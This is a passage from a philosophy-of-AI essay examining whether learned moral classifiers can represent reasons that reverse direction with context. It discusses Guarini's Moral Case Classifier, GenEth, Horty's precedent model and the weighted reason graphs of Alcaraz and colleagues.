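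According to ultra holism, the features of a case contribute nothing separately, and only the whole combination counts. If someone kills to free herself from a burden that was forced on her, for example, neither the killing nor the freedom matters on its own. Guarini objects that cases resemble one another by sharing some features and differing in others. If the individual features make no difference, all cases are equally alike, and a learner could not classify a new case by its resemblance to old ones.

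According to extreme holism, the killing and the freedom each count in some direction in this case, but neither has a tendency that carries over to other cases. Guarini imagines a learner who has judged one case with features 1 and 2 and another with features 2, 3 and 4. When she meets a case with features 1 and 4, she cannot assume that either feature counts in the same direction as before, because those directions depended on the earlier contexts. She would have to store every case separately, as in a lookup table, and the new case would have no entry. If the extreme holist replies that the learner can carry something over, Guarini answers that she is then applying default tendencies, which makes the view a form of moderate holism.

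Moderate holism escapes this objection, but Guarini criticizes the way Dancy identifies defaults. Dancy holds that a feature needs explaining only when it departs from its default. In Guarini's example, a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and the people trapped inside can save themselves only by killing him. Guarini's colleagues often ask him to explain how the killing could still count against the act, even though killing counts against an act by default.

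His explanation compares the killing with two variants. In one, the people can get out by gravely wounding the man, and in the other, they only have to ask him to exert himself a little. Morally, the killing is much more like the wounding than the request. That would be hard to explain if saving the others had removed the moral objection to the killing, since there is no such objection to the request. Comparisons like this could also help experimenters tell outweighing from disabling.

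Guarini prefers contributory standards that fix whether a feature counts for or against an act, subject to a surveyable list of conditions, but let its weight vary. He thinks this accounts for much of the variation that holists care about. He interprets his small network, trained on cases of killing and allowing to die, in the same way.

### Does extreme holism collapse?

The lookup-table objection works against ultra holism, which leaves a learner nothing to generalize from. It is less convincing against extreme holism, because it depends on the assumption that a learner can carry over only each feature's individual direction to new cases. A learner could also carry over a relation between features.

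Suppose the 20 features come in ten pairs. A pair adds 1 to an act's score if both of its features are present or both are absent, and subtracts 1 if only one is present. Adding a feature then raises the score by 2 when its partner is present and lowers it by 2 when its partner is absent. Across all the cases, every feature counts for an act as often as it counts against it, so none has a default direction. But the pattern is easy to learn, because there are only 190 possible pairs of features. A learner that finds the ten that matter can score any of the million cases, including combinations nobody has judged.

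Guarini could answer that "counts in favour when its partner is present" is itself a tendency. If so, extreme holism collapses, but only into the claim that there is some regularity to learn. The default reasons of moderate holism involve more than that, because a default requires a normal case, and here neither the presence nor the absence of a feature's partner is the normal case.

Real morality probably contains little like the ten pairs. Pain and promises seem to have defaults, and a learner who starts with those defaults will get most ordinary cases right. The example shows only that learning does not require defaults.

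### Parity, the extreme case

The ten pairs are learnable because each feature's effect depends on only one other feature. The parity function removes this advantage. Under parity, an act is acceptable if an odd number of the 20 features are present and wrong otherwise. With two features, this is the exclusive-or pattern from the worked example. With 20, adding any feature flips the verdict, but the direction of the flip depends on all 19 others. No feature has any effect on average. Knowing 19 of the features doesn't help predict the verdict, because the last one can make it go either way.

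Parity is the closest formal analogue of extreme holism. It also makes similarity between cases misleading, because two cases that differ in a single feature always have opposite verdicts.

Still, a learner can learn parity without memorizing every case if it assumes that the verdict depends on whether an odd number of features from some unknown subset are present. Twenty cases, each with a single feature, would then reveal which features belong to the subset. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units can also compute the full parity function, but it is hard to get a network to find such a rule through the usual small adjustments to its weights.

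Each adjustment to a parameter depends on how well the labels correlate with the changes in output that the adjustment would cause. There are 1,048,576 parity rules on 20 features, one for each subset, and no two of them are correlated across the full set of cases. The squared correlations between any one quantity and all of these rules therefore add up to 1. Their average is 1 in 1,048,576, so the correlation with a typical rule is about 1/1,024. In a sample of 1,000 cases, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/32. Distinguishing the real signal from chance would take roughly a million cases, which is as many as the full set contains.

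Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved a general result of this kind in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). In their experiments, training became harder as the number of features grew, and at about 30 features the networks did no better than chance. But Boaz Barak and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary training can discover parity rules that involve only a few features hidden among many irrelevant ones, though the training needed grows steeply with the number of features in the rule.

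### What a limited set of cases can teach

How hard a form of holism is to learn therefore depends mainly on how many other features can affect each feature's contribution. For 20 features, the table gives the number of quantities a model must estimate, including the baseline score.

| What a feature's contribution depends on | Quantities to estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 21 |
| Other features taken singly | 211 |
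| Other features taken singly or in pairs | 1,351 |
| Any combination of the other features | 1,048,576 |

If the labels are exact scores, a learner needs at least as many cases as there are quantities to estimate, unless it can assume that most of those quantities are zero. Yes/no labels and disagreement between judges increase the number of cases needed. But the reversal in the worked example, where harm changes whether enjoyment counts for or against an action, belongs in the second row, as do most of the examples holists give, such as the effect of coercion on a promise.

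The training cases must also include the combinations of features that reverse a reason's direction. If two features each occur independently in 5% of cases, they occur together in 1 case in 400, and a sample of 1,000 should contain two or three examples. Three such features occur together in 1 case in 8,000, so the sample will probably contain none. A reversal that depends on several rare circumstances can therefore be impossible to learn from the data, even if it is simple to state.

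A more abstract description can shorten the list of exceptions to a principle. In an example from Tsu, the condition that a promise binds "unless its content is immoral" covers both a promise to kill a friend's enemy and a promise to strangle his neighbour's cat. Tsu still doubts that people could manage all the rules that morality would need. The number of rules is a serious problem for someone who has to consult them one by one, but a much smaller problem for a network with thousands of parameters. However, the abstract condition only helps a model that can recognize immoral content, and the model has to learn to do that too.

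A model can learn from limited data when a reason reverses direction, if the reversal depends on one or two common circumstances or on a single abstract property that the model can recognize in many different cases. If the direction depends on the whole case at once, the model will not learn it without the right built-in assumptions.

### Can moral truths fill the gaps?

Training cases always leave gaps, which a model would ideally fill by inference. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, questions whether this is possible in ethics. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that "all the true things are connected in the world" while lies don't fit in. If Amodei is right, a language model could in principle use the truths it has to recover missing ones and correct errors.

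Queloz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Suppose a three-by-three grid contains a single x, and we have a list of statements about where it is not. If someone deletes the statement that the x is not in the third column, we can infer that statement from the rest, which place the x in the middle row and rule out that row's third square. Truths about geography support each other in the same way. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and anyone who believes otherwise is mistaken.

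Value pluralists think moral truths are different because there are many distinct values, which can conflict irreducibly and have no common scale. Honesty may require someone to tell a friend the truth while kindness requires her not to, and this conflict doesn't show that either belief is false. The outweighed value still counts, like any outweighed reason. Queloz concludes that, to the extent that pluralism is true, a model cannot rely on consistency and coherence to extend or correct what it learned about morality. Filtering its moral beliefs for consistency could even make them less accurate.

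The best reply is that reasons can conflict even if each one counts in a regular way. In the same case, honesty can favour telling someone the truth while kindness favours keeping quiet. A model that has seen many lies may infer that dishonesty counts against a new one, even without a formula for weighing dishonesty against kindness. Pluralism makes the verdict harder to predict when strong reasons are closely matched, but it does not prevent a model from learning which way each reason counts.

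Queloz concedes that a more sophisticated model could approximate which considerations are normatively relevant by reliably predicting what people would consider relevant, though it would have to fill gaps to do this for new cases. But he thinks nobody can delegate their own judgement about which consideration matters most to them in the situation. That would be a reason for people to keep making their own decisions even if a model had learned the direction of every reason correctly.

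His argument is stronger on correcting errors. A false statement about where Prague is conflicts with thousands of true ones, so it is easy to detect. A surprising moral label is harder to interpret. If enjoyment raises the score of nearly every act in a training set but lowers it in three, those three labels could be mistakes or the only evidence of a reversal. A model that smooths out exceptions will treat them as mistakes, and consistency with the other labels cannot show whether the model is right. Finding out would require more judged cases of the same rare kind.

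## Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without moral rules, and Guarini trained one to test this suggestion. His Moral Case Classifier classifies short descriptions of killings and deaths as permissible or impermissible. He explains in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wanted to understand how people reason about ethics, not to build ethical sensitivity into robots. He developed the work in papers from 2006 to 2013, and argued that holism describes the trained network less well than principles that fix the direction in which each feature counts.

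### Reading a case one phrase at a time

Every case involves two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. A case can also include one or more of six motives, such as revenge, and one or more of eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. Guarini (2013) gives three examples in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*. Killing to make money is labelled impermissible, and so is allowing someone to die out of revenge. Killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent is labelled permissible when it saves many innocent lives.

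The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. The program enters a case into the input units one phrase at a time, with each phrase represented by its own vector (a list of numbers). For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", it first enters the vector for Jill. The hidden units compute their values, and the program copies those values into the context units. It then enters the vector for "kills", and the hidden units combine it with the copied values. This continues until the last phrase, so the context units act as a working memory and the final hidden values represent the whole case. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

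The network learns what a phrase contributes only from verdicts on cases that contain it. Guarini points out that the network could not detect that a rape and an enslavement both violate someone's autonomy, because the two descriptions share no phrase. A second system could add "violates autonomy" to each description, but the network would then need training on cases that include the new phrase.

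### Verdicts on unfinished cases

In the 2013 simulations, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. He had compared two training methods in earlier work. In straight training, the target stays at 0 until the program has entered the whole case. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case while the program is still entering it. Subcase training was always faster, and it trained some networks that straight training could not. Guarini used it for all of the 2013 results.

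Subcase training also gives the network more information about reasons than a single verdict on each act would. If the target is −1 after "Jill kills Jack" and changes to 1 after "in self-defence", the two targets form a minimal pair, which indicates that self-defence counted in favour of the act in that context. A network trained only on final verdicts has to learn this from differences between cases.

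### Two probes for direction

Guarini concentrates on cases modelled on a thought experiment in the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 article on abortion. Music lovers kidnap someone and connect her to a famous violinist, who needs her kidneys and will die if she disconnects herself. Thomson argued that if she may disconnect herself, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people accept the first claim but reject the second, because they think that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die while abortion kills. Guarini does not endorse this view, but his labels match it. They classify allowing someone to die as permissible when it brings freedom from an imposed burden, and killing someone for the same freedom as impermissible.

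To find out which way each feature counts, Guarini gave the trained network two unusual cases. One was "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence. The network classified it as impermissible, and did the same when Jill killed Jack. In the other, he replaced the verb with a vector the network had never seen, so the case amounted to "Jill (blank) Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results". The network classified this as permissible.

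Guarini infers that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in favour. He writes in one passage that the freedom outweighs the killing, making the combination permissible. But in the outputs he reports, all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases that combine killing with this freedom are impermissible, so on his account the killing must outweigh the freedom.

Both probes are weaker evidence than they seem. Every training case had at least one motive or consequence, so Guarini can say he never directly trained the network on a bare killing. But if subcase training set a target of −1 as soon as the program had entered "Jill kills Jack", the network had already learned the answer. The blank-verb probe has no comparison with "Jill (blank) Jack" followed by nothing. If the network calls that permissible too, the verdict doesn't show that freedom contributed anything. An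 unfamiliar vector can also push the hidden units in an arbitrary direction, so a researcher would need to try many blanks.

Even if both results are reliable, they concern the two features separately. Guarini recognizes that killing and freedom might each contribute something alone but form an indivisible whole when they occur together. He looks for evidence against this possibility in the hidden layer.

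### Finding directions in the hidden layer

After the program enters a case, each of the 24 hidden units holds a number. Guarini treats these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 24-dimensional space. The 59 training cases and 267 test cases give 326 points, which he analyses with two statistical tools.

In principal component analysis, the first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The method does not use the verdicts. If the points formed a long, thin cloud, the first component would run along its length, and a point's score on it would measure how far along the cloud the point lay. Guarini displayed the first 14 components by drawing each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed its scores.

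The first component separated the verdicts completely, with impermissible cases on the right and permissible ones on the left. Cases with more features such as killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocent people were generally further right. Those with more features such as self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden or relief from extreme suffering were generally further left. Guarini found a similar pattern in the fifth component. Permissible cases scored high if they included freedom from a burden or the saving of many innocent lives, and even higher if they included both.

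He argues that this pattern would be mysterious if killing to gain freedom counted only as an indivisible whole, because its separate features seem to affect the verdicts in regular ways.

The separation of the verdicts is less informative, because any network of this design that gets the verdicts right must have it, including one that has learned a reversal. The output unit multiplies each hidden value by a parameter and adds the results, so it can give the right verdicts only if a flat boundary separates the two classes in the hidden values.

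The second tool is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cluster relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. For a point x and a cluster with mean m and covariance matrix S (which records how the coordinates vary together), the distance is

D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

Suppose a cluster has a standard deviation of 3 from east to west and 1 from north to south, and the two coordinates vary independently. A point 3 units east of the centre has a distance of 1, while a point 3 units north has a distance of 3. The northern point is more unusual for that cluster, even though both points are 3 units from the centre in a straight line.

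### An impermissible case among the permissible ones

In one case, Jill kills Jack to obtain freedom from an imposed burden, and as a result she is free from being bedridden for nine months and from an invasion of privacy. Guarini intends the case to resemble the abortion of a very difficult pregnancy resulting from rape. He trained the network to classify it as impermissible, and it does. The most surprising result is that the network's hidden values for this case are closer, by Mahalanobis distance, to the centre of the permissible cases than to the centre of the impermissible ones.

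In Guarini's plots, the case is at the far end of the impermissible group but only about 6 from the centre of the permissible group. In 24 dimensions, the mean squared distance of a cluster's members from their own centre is about 24, so a typical member is nearly 5 away. If Guarini calculated the distance from all 24 hidden units, this killing is only slightly further from the permissible centre than a typical permissible case.

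Guarini considers whether the number of training examples could explain the result. Killing is combined with freedom from a burden in 4 training cases and 33 test cases, all impermissible. Allowing to die is combined with freedom from a burden in the same number of training and test cases, all permissible. Because the counts match, he concludes that they did not skew the result.

Guarini's own explanation is that the network weights the reasons twice, first in the connections leading to the hidden layer and then in those leading to the output. In both sets of connections, killing counts against the act and freedom counts in favour, but freedom is stronger in the first set and killing is stronger in the second. He therefore describes the network in terms of weak contributory standards, which fix a reason's direction but not its weight.

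He gives independent examples of why a weight might vary. If bank robbers carefully plan to shoot the tellers, the planning makes the killing worse. In a defensive war, planning may make killing less bad if it is meant to keep the killing within the laws of war. Killing counts against the act in both cases, but planning changes how much weight it carries.

The result can be explained without the double weighing. The output unit is sensitive to only one direction in the hidden space, while Mahalanobis distance depends on all 24 dimensions. Suppose there were only two dimensions, and the network classified a case as impermissible whenever its first coordinate was positive. Let the impermissible cases centre on (2, 0) and the permissible ones on (−2, 5), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A case at (1, 5) would be classified as impermissible, but its distance is 3 from the permissible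 centre and about 5.1 from the impermissible one. Its second coordinate puts it near the permissible cases but doesn't affect the verdict.

Something similar could explain Guarini's case. It contains three phrases about relief from burdens, and he notes that many of the training cases with those phrases were permissible. The hidden layer has to encode which phrases it has received, so cases that share many phrases may end up close together whatever each phrase contributes to the verdict.

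The measure of distance also affects the result. Because Mahalanobis distance divides by a cluster's spread, it can place a case nearer to a widely scattered cluster than to a compact one whose centre is closer in a straight line. Guarini says he has no essential commitment to this measure and knows of no studies of how people judge the similarity of moral cases. He thinks his argument would hold under a different measure, because any measure of overall similarity would depend on the features that cases share.

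### Contrast cases and changes of mind

Guarini was interested in this mismatch because it might explain how people change their moral judgements. In his 2006 work on the classifier, he had already dealt with reclassification and considered contrast cases as a way to test and revise a verdict. A contrast case resembles the disputed case except in some respect that might matter. If someone thinks a killing is permissible because it saves many lives, one can ask her about the same killing if it saved no lives. If her verdict stays the same, saving lives did not make the difference, and she may need to reconsider her explanation or her verdict. Guarini concluded that particularism has some legitimate insights but may underestimate the role of certain kinds of principles.

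In his 2013 work, Guarini uses the hidden layer to describe how such a revision might begin. Someone judges that disconnecting the violinist is permissible and that abortion after rape is not, then notices that the cases seem similar. Judging them differently is not a contradiction, but if she accepts the similarity, she should either name a relevant difference or change one of her verdicts. Guarini suggests that the feeling of similarity might come from a fast, unreflective process like the classifier's hidden layer. If such a process places a case she judges impermissible among the permissible ones, she could be open to persuasion about that case. The classifier does not make such revisions, and Guarini calls it a crude, toy-like approximation of unreflective classification.

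When a contrast case differs from another case in only one feature, the pair provides half of the four-case test because it shows what the feature does in one context. Concluding that the feature always counts in that direction requires assuming that it does not reverse in other contexts, which is the point in dispute.

### A modified isolation test

The bare killing resembles the isolation test, in which a feature is the only relevant one. Dancy also objects to that test because a feature may need other relevant facts to count at all. For example, a promise may give someone a reason to do what she promised only if she is able to do it. If we ignore everything else that is relevant, we also ignore whether she can keep the promise, so it is unclear what the promise contributes.

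Guarini accepts the objection and changes the test. We now remove only the other contributors, meaning features that themselves count for or against the act, rather than everything else that is relevant. We keep the enabling and disabling conditions, which determine whether a feature counts at all. To find out how killing counts, for example, we set aside any lying or promise-breaking but keep the facts that determine whether killing counts.

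Guarini acknowledges that this isolation test can identify the direction of a reason only if no other contributor is also an enabler or disabler. If gaining freedom both favoured an act and stopped killing from counting against it, then to apply the test we would have to remove the freedom because it is a contributor and keep it because it is a disabler.

That condition excludes some of the cases where a reversal is most likely. In the worked example, the harm an act does is a reason against it and also determines which way the agent's enjoyment counts. With the harm removed, enjoyment would count in favour of the act, so Guarini's test would miss the reversal. The four-case test avoids this problem because it measures the effect of enjoyment both with and without the harm.

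### Was there a reversal to learn?

A network is likely to learn a reversal only if its training data contain one. Guarini describes no phrase that changes the verdict to permissible in some contexts and to impermissible in others. He lists freedom from a burden only as a feature that makes acts permissible, and killing only as one that makes them impermissible.

A simple rule with fixed weights reproduces all the individual results described above. Killing counts −7, allowing someone to die −1, and a motive of revenge or money −3. Each phrase about relief from a burden counts +2. Self-defence, defending the innocent and saving many innocent lives count +4 each. An act is permissible if its total is above zero.

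| Case | Total | Label or output reported by Guarini |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to make money | −10 | impermissible |
| Allowing to die out of revenge | −4 | impermissible |
| Killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent, many innocent lives saved | +5 | permissible |
| Allowing to die, freedom from a burden results | +1 | permissible |
| Killing, freedom from a burden results | −5 | impermissible |
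| Killing with three phrases about relief from burdens | −1 | impermissible |
| Bare killing | −7 | impermissible |
| Blank verb, freedom from a burden results | +2 | permissible |

These weights are invented, and many others would work equally well. But they show that the verdicts don't require any reason to change direction, or even weight, so a strict atomist could accept every row.

The full set of 326 cases might still contain a reversal. All 37 cases that combine killing with freedom from a burden are impermissible. Suppose one of them also included self-defence, and the same killing in self-defence without the freedom was permissible. Adding freedom would then have changed the verdict from permissible to impermissible. If adding freedom also changed the verdict on a case of allowing someone to die from impermissible to permissible, the data would contain a reversal. Anyone with the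 full list could check by comparing cases that differ in a single phrase.

Unless such an exception turns up, the classifier had nothing holistic to learn, and its success doesn't count against holism. Guarini did not need to exclude reversals on principle. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he mentions that someone might think allowing to die counts against an act in some circumstances and in favour of it in others. He adds that his arguments would still hold if killing could reverse direction under certain conditions, as long as those conditions could be stated briefly and in non-moral terms. His cases do not seem to include such a reversal.

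The classifier is better evidence on Dancy's suggestion about learning without rules. Guarini gave his network only cases and verdicts, yet principles about killing and freedom describe much of what it learned. So a network's judgements can still fit principles even if it was never given any. But this pattern may have come from the labels, which Guarini chose himself.

### What average directions leave open

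Guarini's analysis of the hidden layer is a reasonable argument against the view that only whole cases count. It is a much weaker argument against the view that a feature can change direction with context, because individual features can shape the hidden space even when one of them does.

The first network in the worked example shows this. Its three hidden units compute F (enjoyment), C (harm) and FC, so the hidden values are (0, 0, 0) for neither feature, (1, 0, 0) for enjoyment only, (0, 1, 0) for harm only and (1, 1, 1) for both. The enjoyable, harmful act is closer to the cases that share one of its features (a distance of about 1.4) than to the case with neither (about 1.7). Adding enjoyment always raises the first hidden unit by 1, but it raises the score by 2 for a harmless act and lowers it by 2 for a harmful one. The same change in part of the hidden space can therefore accompany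 opposite changes in the output.

Guarini's first principal component is more closely related to the verdict than that hidden unit is, since it separates the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. But a general tendency along this component can still have exceptions. A feature's average effect can look like a contributory standard even though the effect reverses in a minority of contexts, as with enjoyment when nine in ten training cases were harmless.

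Guarini also says that killing reliably puts a case further to the right than similar cases without killing. Comparing similar cases is more convincing than comparing averages because it holds more of the context fixed. But to rule out reversals, we would need to know how many pairs he compared and whether any moved the other way. He calls his analysis preliminary and says he has not done enough to tell whether some features also amplify or attenuate others.

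### Running the four-case test on the classifier

The classifier's own vocabulary is enough to run the test. For freedom from a burden, the four cases are

| | No further phrase | "Freedom from imposed burden results" |
|---|---|---|
| Jill allows Jack to die | a | b |
| Jill kills Jack | c | d |

The effect of freedom is b − a when Jill allows Jack to die and d − c when she kills him. Guarini's account predicts that both differences are positive, though not necessarily equal. If one were positive and the other negative, the effect of freedom would have reversed direction. The verdicts alone can't show whether this happens, because c and d are both impermissible. A researcher would have to read the output unit's total before it is converted into a verdict. That total can show whether freedom made the killing slightly more or less acceptable.

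She could then repeat the test for every phrase. There are 2¹⁴ × 4 = 65,536 possible descriptions, ignoring the order of the phrases, because each of the fourteen motives and consequences can be present or absent, and there are two acts and two ways of assigning Jack and Jill to the roles. A computer could quickly run a network of 57 units on all of them. Many combinations would make little sense, so she should give more weight to pairs made by deleting one phrase from the original 326 cases. She should also retrain the network from several random starting points, since networks that give the same verdicts can have differently organized hidden layers.

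The order of the phrases could also matter, because the network processes them one at a time. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compared two networks that classify moral situations, only one of which was subject to order effects. That network had advantages in learning and tolerating noise, so sensitivity to order is not simply a defect. But it complicates the four-case test, because if freedom appears to reverse direction only when it comes last, the cause may be its position rather than the moral context.

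The most useful addition would be a network known to contain a reversal. A researcher could add harmless acts and the motive of enjoyment to Guarini's cases, and label each case −1 for wrong, 0 for permissible or 1 for good, so that the labels preserve the reversal from the worked example. Once the network had learned these labels, she could apply Guarini's tools to its hidden layer. If the principal components and distances still suggested that every feature had a fixed direction, she could not use them to show that his original network contained no reversals.

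## Models that store reasons explicitly: GenEth, precedent factors and weighted graphs

Guarini had to search a hidden layer for signs of reasons because his network stored what it learned as unlabelled numbers. Other systems also learn from judged cases but store their reasons in a form people can read, such as a list of duties or a labelled graph. One can often tell from the format alone whether such a system could represent a reason that changes direction with context.

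### GenEth and its lower bounds

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that helps ethicists turn their judgements about particular dilemmas into a general principle. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, want machines to act on explicit principles that ethicists agree on, and to make no decisions where ethicists disagree.

In GenEth, each dilemma is a choice between two actions. An ethicist names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and says which action is better. GenEth infers a duty to maximize or minimize each feature. Every action has a score on each duty, usually from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction.

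One of their examples is a car that can take over from its driver. The table shows the scores for two cases in which the driver is speeding. It leaves out two duties on which every score is zero.

| | Respect driver's autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse: take control | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| No excuse: leave driver alone | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Driving to hospital: take control | −1 | 1 | −1 |
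| Driving to hospital: leave driver alone | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The car should take control when the driver has no excuse and leave the driver alone when they are on the way to hospital. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives differences of −2, 4 and 0 in the first case and 2, −2 and 2 in the second.

The program learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule that fits all the examples. It starts with a principle on which all actions are equally good. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer endorses any wrong preference. If this also rules out a correct preference, the program adds an alternative clause. From six driving cases it learned that one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

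- it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane
- it scores at least 1 higher on preventing collisions
- it scores at least 1 higher on preventing imminent harm
- it scores at least 1 higher on keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 lower on preventing imminent harm
- it scores at most 1 lower on each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing imminent harm

The trip to hospital reverses the verdict on taking control without changing the direction of any duty. Keeping to the speed limit still favours taking control, but the danger to the passenger outweighs it. The duties also interact in the fourth condition, where a better score on the speed limit is enough only if the other action isn't much better at preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson chose this kind of rule because they had already proved that fixed weights for duties could not capture such relationships.

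But GenEth cannot represent a reversal. Every clause has the form

Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ

where Δd is the difference between the two actions on a duty and v is the minimum that the clause requires. If an action's score on one duty rises and nothing else changes, it still meets every minimum it met before. The other action's advantage on that duty shrinks, so it cannot meet any new ones. Satisfying a duty more fully therefore never counts against an action.

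Suppose an ethicist nevertheless tries to teach GenEth the worked example, with a duty to maximize enjoyment and a duty to minimize harm. She first says that a picnic the agent enjoys is better than the same picnic without enjoyment. The difference is 0 on harm and 1 on enjoyment. She then says that a beating the attacker enjoys is worse than the same beating without enjoyment. Both beatings are equally harmful, so the difference is again 0 on harm and 1 on enjoyment. In GenEth's representation, she has called the same difference both an improvement and a deterioration.

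Anderson and Anderson designed GenEth to detect contradictions like this. The ethicist can resolve one by adding a feature that distinguishes the cases or by scoring existing features on a wider range. A wider range can't help here, because any clause that accepts a fall in enjoyment when all else is equal also accepts a rise, so she has to add a feature such as cruelty, with a duty to minimize it. Renaming the features this way, as in the worked example, gives the right verdicts, but the ethicist is the one who recognizes the reversal, and the program learns only the direction of the new duty.

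Five ethicists answered 28 questions to test GenEth's principles in four domains, including medication reminders and search and rescue. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed on all 28. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Training cases made up 60% of the questions. A format in which reasons cannot reverse direction could still achieve high agreement, since the driving cases contain no reversals.

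### Factors in legal precedent

Researchers in AI and law have long worked on a similar problem, because judges also decide new cases by comparing them with earlier ones. Many of their systems describe a case as a set of factors, which are typical facts that each favour either the plaintiff or the defendant. In a trade secret dispute, for example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant signed a confidentiality agreement and weaker if the plaintiff told outsiders the secret. CATO, a program that teaches law students to argue from cases, uses 26 factors.

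The philosopher John Horty's reason model is a theory of how such precedents constrain later decisions. A precedent consists of the factors present in a case, the outcome and the winning side's reason, which is a set of factors favouring that side. The decision implies that this reason has priority over all the opposing factors in the case. A later court can decide either way as long as its decision doesn't contradict the priorities implied by earlier decisions.

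Horty thinks people also reason this way outside the law, for instance when they develop the norms of a small group. He and the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms piece by piece in the same way. In *Towards a generalized Reason model* (2024), Thoelke similarly aims in the long term for a transparent and verifiable representation of norms that a machine could acquire automatically.

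To apply the model to moral cases, let the two sides be "permissible" and "wrong". Suppose a precedent holds that hurting an attacker was permissible because it was self-defence. Self-defence then has priority over the harm to the attacker. In a new case, the agent also enjoys hurting the attacker. If enjoyment is a factor on the "permissible" side, as the picnic example suggests, the new case has everything that supported the earlier verdict plus one more factor, so the model requires the verdict "permissible". A judge who thinks the enjoyment made the act wrong would have to rank the harm above self-defence, which contradicts the precedent.

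Moving enjoyment to the "wrong" side would let the judge condemn the act, because the new case would then contain an opposing factor that the precedent lacked. But enjoyment would then count against picnics too. In this model, as in GenEth, any factor can be outweighed but none can change sides.

Later work relaxes other assumptions of the model, including the assumption that a case is a flat list of factors. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations, so a new case rarely matches a precedent exactly. CATO therefore groups its factors under more abstract ones, and an advocate can replace a factor missing from the new case with another from the same group. Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* defends a version of the reason model with such a hierarchy against Trevor Bench-Capon, who argues that these intermediate factors play no part in how precedents constrain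 decisions. One of his objections, which concerns weight rather than direction, is that different facts can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths.

A hierarchy can indirectly represent a reversal if one fact can support intermediate factors on opposite sides. For example, enjoyment could support "the act benefits the agent", which favours the act, and also "the act is cruel", which counts against it. Its overall effect would then depend on which factor mattered more in the case. But each link would still have a fixed direction, so the model would represent enjoyment as two constant reasons rather than one that changes direction.

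Canavotto's *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* drops the assumption that past decisions are consistent with each other. Its case base could include both the precedent on self-defence and a contrary verdict on the case with enjoyment, but the model would treat them as conflicting, whereas a holist thinks both could be correct. Other models replace yes/no factors with dimensions, such as how many outsiders know the secret. The values of a dimension have a fixed order, from most favourable to one side to most favourable to the other, so the direction is again built in.

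### Weighted graphs of reasons

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) gives context a more explicit role by representing a moral situation as a graph that contains reasons and the facts that modify them. Each reason has four parts: a fact, the option it bears on, a default weight of zero or more, and a symbol showing whether the reason is for or against that option.

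Amplifiers, attenuators and undercutters (their word for disablers) act on a reason instead of an option. These facts also have default weights, and other facts can modify them. The graph must contain no loops, so the calculation can start with the facts that nothing modifies and work towards the reasons.

The simplest of their four formulas for the final weight f of a reason r is

f(r) = u(r) × max(0, w(r) + A⁺ − A⁻)

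Here w(r) is the default weight, A⁺ is the sum of the final weights of the amplifiers, and A⁻ is the same sum for the attenuators. The term u(r) is 0 if any undercutter of the reason has a positive final weight, and 1 otherwise. Each option's total is the weight of the reasons for it minus the weight of the reasons against it. The options with the highest total are permissible, and if only one option has that total, it is required.

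In their example, a woman's mother has given her a piece of cake and made her promise to eat it. The woman must either eat the cake or give it to her hungry niece. Both would enjoy it, but the niece stole a toy earlier that day, and it seems unfair to reward her. The example then adds that the niece sincerely regrets the theft, which attenuates the reason against giving her the cake by 2, and that the mother releases the woman from her promise, which undercuts the reason to keep it.

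| Reason | Direction | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman promised to eat the cake | for eating | 2 | 0 |
| The woman would enjoy it | for eating | 2 | 2 |
| The niece is hungry | for giving | 3 | 3 |
| The niece would enjoy it | for giving | 2 | 2 |
| The niece stole a toy | against giving | 3 | 1 |

Without the two further facts, eating has 2 + 2 = 4 and giving has 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so the woman is required to eat the cake. With both facts, eating has 0 + 2 = 2 and giving has 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so she is required to give it away. With only the regret, both totals are 4, and with only the release, both are 2, so in either case both options are permissible. Together, the two facts reverse the verdict, but every reason that still has weight counts in its original direction.

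### Writing a reversal as two reasons

Alcaraz and colleagues introduce modifiers and undercutters so that their model can express any view from extreme atomism to extreme holism, including views that allow a reason to reverse direction. But these can't reverse a reason by themselves, because a reason's direction is part of its definition and its weight can't fall below zero.

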